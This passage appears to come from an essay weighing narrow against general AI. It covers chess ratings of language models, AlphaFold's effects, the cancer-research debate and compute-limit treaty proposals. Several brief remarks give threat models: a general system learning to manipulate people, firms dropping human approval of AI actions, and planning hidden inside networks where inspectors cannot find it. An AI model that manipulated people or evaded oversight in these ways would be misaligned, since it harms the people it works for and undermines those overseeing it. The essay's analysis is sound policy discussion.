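Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that humans are good at what their ancestors needed, and that we don't notice the tasks we can't do. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can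 handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Part of the case for specialists is the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose a sequence begins 0, 1, 0, 1. If every continuation is equally likely, a program that predicts the pattern will continue is right about the next digit half the time, and so is one that predicts it will break. A method does well only if its assumptions suit the problems it is used on.

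This is weak evidence for narrow AI because the problems people care about are not a random sample of all possible problems. Many involve the same arithmetic, physics and language, so one set of assumptions could suit many of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about limited resources is better. A network of fixed size that has to store Roman history has less room for information about proteins, and training on one task can make a network worse at another. Their main example of what specialisation can achieve is AlphaFold, and they doubt that an AI built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either. Some large language models send each input to a specialised part of the network, and Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as a concession to specialisation.

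In practice, a company that sells a general model to everyone can spend much more than one that sells only to structural biologists. If its budget is 1,000 times the specialist's, it can spend 1 per cent of that on proteins and still outspend the specialist by ten to one.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They argue that future developers may need to know less about proteins to build a good folding system, but that the system would still benefit from training only on proteins.

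However, they want a system that can quickly learn to exceed humans at any important task and specialise as required. That is not the kind of narrowness that would make AI safe, because such a system could presumably learn to manipulate people as quickly as it learned to predict protein structures. The nearness version of the entanglement claim implies that it would be one of the more dangerous designs, even if every copy in use did only one job.

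### Chess in 2026

General-purpose models have become decent chess players but are still far behind dedicated programs. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models play 32 games each against chess engines of known strength. On the Lichess website's rating scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071, while the median grandmaster is rated 2730.

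The dedicated network in the same study was a version of Leela, with its search turned off. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives its rating as 2987. In this system, a player rated *d* points higher than the opponent should score, on average,

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw ½. Leela's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is 786 points, so Gemini should score about one point in every 93 games. Leela's network has 240 million weights, which is tiny by the standards of general-purpose models, and it plays much better still when it can search.

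Newer models have narrowed the gap. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* puts Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, at 2243, but after only 13 games the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement, with Gemini 4 Carbon rated 333 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro at chess in a competition where models play only each other. If all of that gain carried over to the Lichess scale, which is doubtful, Gemini 4 Carbon would be rated about 2534, still some 450 points below Leela without search.

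The competition covers ten games, including poker, bargaining and a word-association game, and Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first overall. Plomecka and colleagues had 15 AI researchers rate how much each game depends on six skills, including planning, language and understanding other minds, and used the ratings to estimate each model's strength in each skill. Gemini 4 Carbon was at or near the top in all six. This fits the entanglement claim, but all six estimates draw on results from the same ten games, so a model that wins most of them will look strong in every skill.

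Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, differ more. Their overall ratings were almost the same, but Opus 5 did better at every board game except chess, while Sol did better at poker and bargaining. So even among general-purpose models, skill at planning moves and skill at dealing with an opponent's hidden intentions don't always improve together.

### Combining the two kinds of system

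Bhaskar and colleagues also built a hybrid called Queen, which connects Leela's network to a small language model. Queen chooses a move and explains it in English, and its rating is 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster. Almost all its chess skill came from the narrow part, Leela's network. When the researchers took an early version of Queen and replaced that network with a written list of the pieces, its rating fell from 1782 to 514, and it lost every game.

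Queen is still 290 points weaker than the Leela network inside it, so some of the skill is lost when it is put into words. Its explanations are fluent, but GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, rated them lower for correct use of chess concepts than GPT-5.6 Sol's own explanations or Gemini's. A hybrid makes a narrow system easier for people to learn from, but it does so by adding a component that learned from human text.

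A general-purpose model can also write a narrow program. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tested chess engines that coding agents had written in many languages. The best reached about 2096 on its scale, which is good for an amateur but far below the best engines. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave models an hour to write a program that plays the video game StarCraft. The best model's programs won only 7 per cent of their games against the three strongest human-written programs. People have worked on those three for years, so a model given more than an hour might do much better.

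Specialist programs have an advantage in predicting protein structure, as they do in chess. Coding agents working without specialist networks are still far behind AlphaFold 3 on proteins with no similar known structure. In both domains, it makes sense for a general-purpose model to run the specialist program.

### Where narrow systems keep their lead

Four domains show what a narrow system needs if it is to stay ahead.

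| Domain | Main source of the necessary information | Help from other subjects | Stronger in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules, through self-play | Very little | Dedicated systems |
| Protein structure | Measured structures and related sequences | Little | Dedicated systems |
| Research mathematics | Logic and centuries of written work | A good deal | General-purpose models |
| Explaining a failed experiment | Papers, instrument records and colleagues | A great deal | General-purpose models |

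Where the useful information comes from seems to matter most. Reading about chess is a poor substitute for playing millions of games, and hardly anyone describes a protein's shape in words, so a model that has read everything ever written has little advantage in either domain. In mathematics the written record is very useful, and some of the new proofs of 2026 combined ideas from different parts of it.

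Narrow systems learn more easily when their results are easy to score, but that isn't enough to keep them ahead. Results in mathematics are easy to score, and general-purpose models lead there anyway. The lower cost of narrow systems is sometimes a more important advantage. A protein designer may want structures for 100,000 candidates, and a small network can produce them for much less money than a large language model that has to reason about each one.

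These advantages may not be permanent. The developer of a general-purpose model could train it on billions of chess positions or on the whole Protein Data Bank, but has little reason to while a free program gives better answers and costs almost nothing to run. Narrow systems may keep their lead in such domains partly because general systems can use them as tools, which also suits companies that make general agents.

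### Do tools turn into agents?

The best-known argument that harmless AI tools won't stay harmless is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. A tool AI only answers questions and leaves people to decide what to do with the answers, while an agent AI chooses actions itself. Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to beat tools.

One reason is economic. A person who has to approve every step is slow, expensive and often wrong, so a firm that lets its AI act will outcompete one that waits for approval. This is most obvious in work like share trading, where a recommendation may be useless a second later.

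The other is that agents become more intelligent. An agent can improve its answers by choosing well which data to learn from, which calculation to do next and when to look something up. Suppose someone wants to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 °C at which a new alloy fails. An agent that picks each test after seeing the last result can try 500 °C first, then 250 or 750, and needs about ten tests, while someone who fixes the whole list in advance needs about 1,000.

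Both arguments have held up well since 2016. AlphaZero gets much of its strength from choosing which continuations to examine. Claude found more working protein binders than typical projects do, partly by choosing for itself which design tools to run and when to rerun them.

An agent can choose actions well without knowing about people, as AlphaZero does. In the alloy example, the agent chooses only temperatures, and knowing about people wouldn't help it find the answer faster. So Gwern's second argument favours agents over tools, but not general agents over narrow ones. A developer could get most of the benefit by giving a narrow system control over its own calculations and a few well-defined experiments.

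The economic argument is harder to answer, because the approvals that slow a firm down include those for purchases, hiring and contracts, which all concern people. Laws can still change what is profitable. Autopilots fly airliners for most of a typical journey, but regulators require human pilots even when airlines would save money without them. This works because every airline faces a similar rule, whereas a country that required human approval for AI decisions would worry about other countries that didn't.

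### What AlphaFold has changed

How much we would lose by choosing narrow AI depends on how useful it can be, and AlphaFold has the longest record. Google DeepMind said in November 2025 that more than three million researchers had used its database of predicted protein structures. According to the company, an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies research policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. Some of that difference may be because productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold sooner.

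AlphaFold has led researchers to measure more protein structures, partly because experiments often produce a blurred image or an ambiguous pattern that a good prediction helps them interpret. In 2022 a group led by Martin Beck and Gerhard Hummer combined AlphaFold's predictions with microscope images to model the nuclear pore, a huge ring of proteins that controls what enters and leaves the cell's nucleus. Their model covered more than 90 per cent of the ring's scaffold.

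AlphaFold can also help researchers decide which proteins to study. In 2024 Andrea Pauli's laboratory in Vienna and its collaborators used it to search for proteins that help a sperm attach to an egg. It predicted that a little-studied protein, TMEM81, would join two others on the sperm's surface. Experiments in fish and mice then showed that males without TMEM81 are infertile.

The effect on medicine is smaller so far. In 2023 Insilico Medicine, a drug-discovery company, reported using an AlphaFold structure to look for a molecule that blocks CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. Within 30 days, the company had made seven molecules and found one that bound weakly to the protein. It found a better one in a second round. That is a fast start, but years of testing still follow. By the end of 2025, five years after AlphaFold 2's success, no regulator had approved a drug designed with AlphaFold,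 which is consistent with how long drug development usually takes.

### Does a cure for cancer need a general system?

Some AI companies justify the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by saying it will cure diseases like cancer. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, disputes this in *AI vs Cancer* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that Aguirre and Tegmark helped found, and it campaigns against the race.

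Speaking to the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky argued that a shortage of intelligence is not holding cancer research back. By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and now doubles every 73 days, but the number of new treatments reaching patients has stayed roughly flat. More than 90 per cent of the drugs that work in mice fail in people. Many cancer trials have to follow patients for five or six years, and the number of patients is limited. Some promising drugs never reach anyone because they wouldn't make enough money. Javorsky's example is new antibiotics, which doctors would use as rarely as possible so that bacteria don't become resistant.

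Covid vaccines are limited evidence that medicine can go much faster. Researchers had already been working on the technology for more than ten years, and they could learn from a trial within weeks whether a vaccine prevented infection.

Javorsky's alternative is narrow AI with better data. AI already detects breast cancer well because it can learn from many scans that specialists have labelled, and it can predict whether a compound will be toxic because it can learn from large libraries of compounds with known effects. She regards AlphaFold as a success for the Protein Data Bank as much as for AI. Cancer research has nothing similar, so she wants more projects like UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years. She compares the National Cancer Institute's yearly budget of $7.2 billion with more than $540 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. But investors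 who gave up on data centres would not necessarily put their money into cancer trials.

An example supports her point about bottlenecks. Suppose a new drug takes four years to design and eight to test. An AI that designs drugs instantly would only cut the total from 12 years to eight. But suppose also that nine in ten drugs fail in trials. If a better predictor of toxicity reduced that to eight in ten, twice as many drugs would succeed for the same number of trials, and the predictor could be a narrow system.

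Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen) draws almost the opposite conclusion. He is a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he favours faster AI development largely because of its benefits for people alive today, including medical ones. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs.

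Barnett's reason is that medical progress depends on the whole economy. More medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners needed other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production, that medical research would not have created. He agrees with Javorsky that clever ideas aren't enough. She concludes that we should fix the other parts of the system, but he thinks we need AI that can do the work in all of them, including running factories, recruiting patients and distributing drugs.

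Barnett also accepts a form of the entanglement claim, although he wants to speed AI up. He thinks general agents are risky for the same reason they are useful, so making them narrower would make them both safer and less useful. That seems right for an agent that has to run a hospital, but it is much less clear for the individual tasks Javorsky lists, each of which could be useful on its own.

Neither of them shows how much sooner general agents would bring the cures, and the number of lives lost by choosing narrow AI depends heavily on this. Cancer kills almost ten million people a year. If general agents would end those deaths ten years sooner than narrow tools, choosing narrow tools would mean up to 100 million more deaths, a little over 1 per cent of the people alive today. Someone who cares only about saving as many of the people alive today as possible should still choose narrow AI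 if general agents would raise the chance of killing everyone by more than that many percentage points.

If general agents would also end most other deaths ten years sooner, the threshold rises to about 7 or 8 per cent. Barnett's position is more reasonable for someone who thinks the risk is well below these figures, but many researchers think it is well above them. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would generally strengthen the case for caution.

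### Exceptions for narrow AI

Several proposals would restrict general AI while letting people keep narrow systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these properties can be very useful, and AlphaFold has only high intelligence. Aguirre proposes the strictest rules for systems with all three, as well as a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations for training any system.

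MIRI published a stricter proposal in November 2025, a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 20 times that many to train GPT-4 in 2022. The body enforcing the treaty could make exceptions for particular uses, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

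AlphaFold 2 would not need an exception, because its training took less than 10<sup>22</sup> calculations. Some newer scientific models would need one. The largest version of Evo 2, the model trained on DNA, has 40 billion weights and read 9.3 trillion letters. Training usually takes about six calculations per weight for each letter, so the total is about

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times (9.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{24}$$

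Evo 2 used more than twice as much computing as MIRI's limit allows, even though it can't hold a conversation. A limit on computing is much easier to check than a limit on what a system knows, but it also restricts some harmless systems, so the exceptions matter.

In a March 2023 article for Time magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He wrote that if he were free to write the laws, he might exempt AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train them on internet text, and would have to stop before the systems "start talking or planning". He said he would drop the exception at once if it made a ban harder to achieve.

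This is a considerable concession from Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists. He evidently thinks that people can build useful biological AI without dangerous abilities, at least up to some level, and that the benefits might justify allowing it. MIRI's draft makes a similar assumption about medicine and driving. Both proposals rely on governments to stop dangerous AI, so the permitted systems only have to be useful in the ordinary sense. Neither proposal implies that a narrow system could achieve a pivotal use.

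Yudkowsky's last condition also shows that he thinks separability has a limit, since he would have no reason to forbid planning if he believed that training on biology could never lead to it. The condition would be hard to enforce, because a network can plan without being designed to, as Leela's does in chess. The researchers who found this already knew what a good plan in chess looks like, whereas an inspector examining a biology model would have to find plans in a field where nobody has comparable knowledge.
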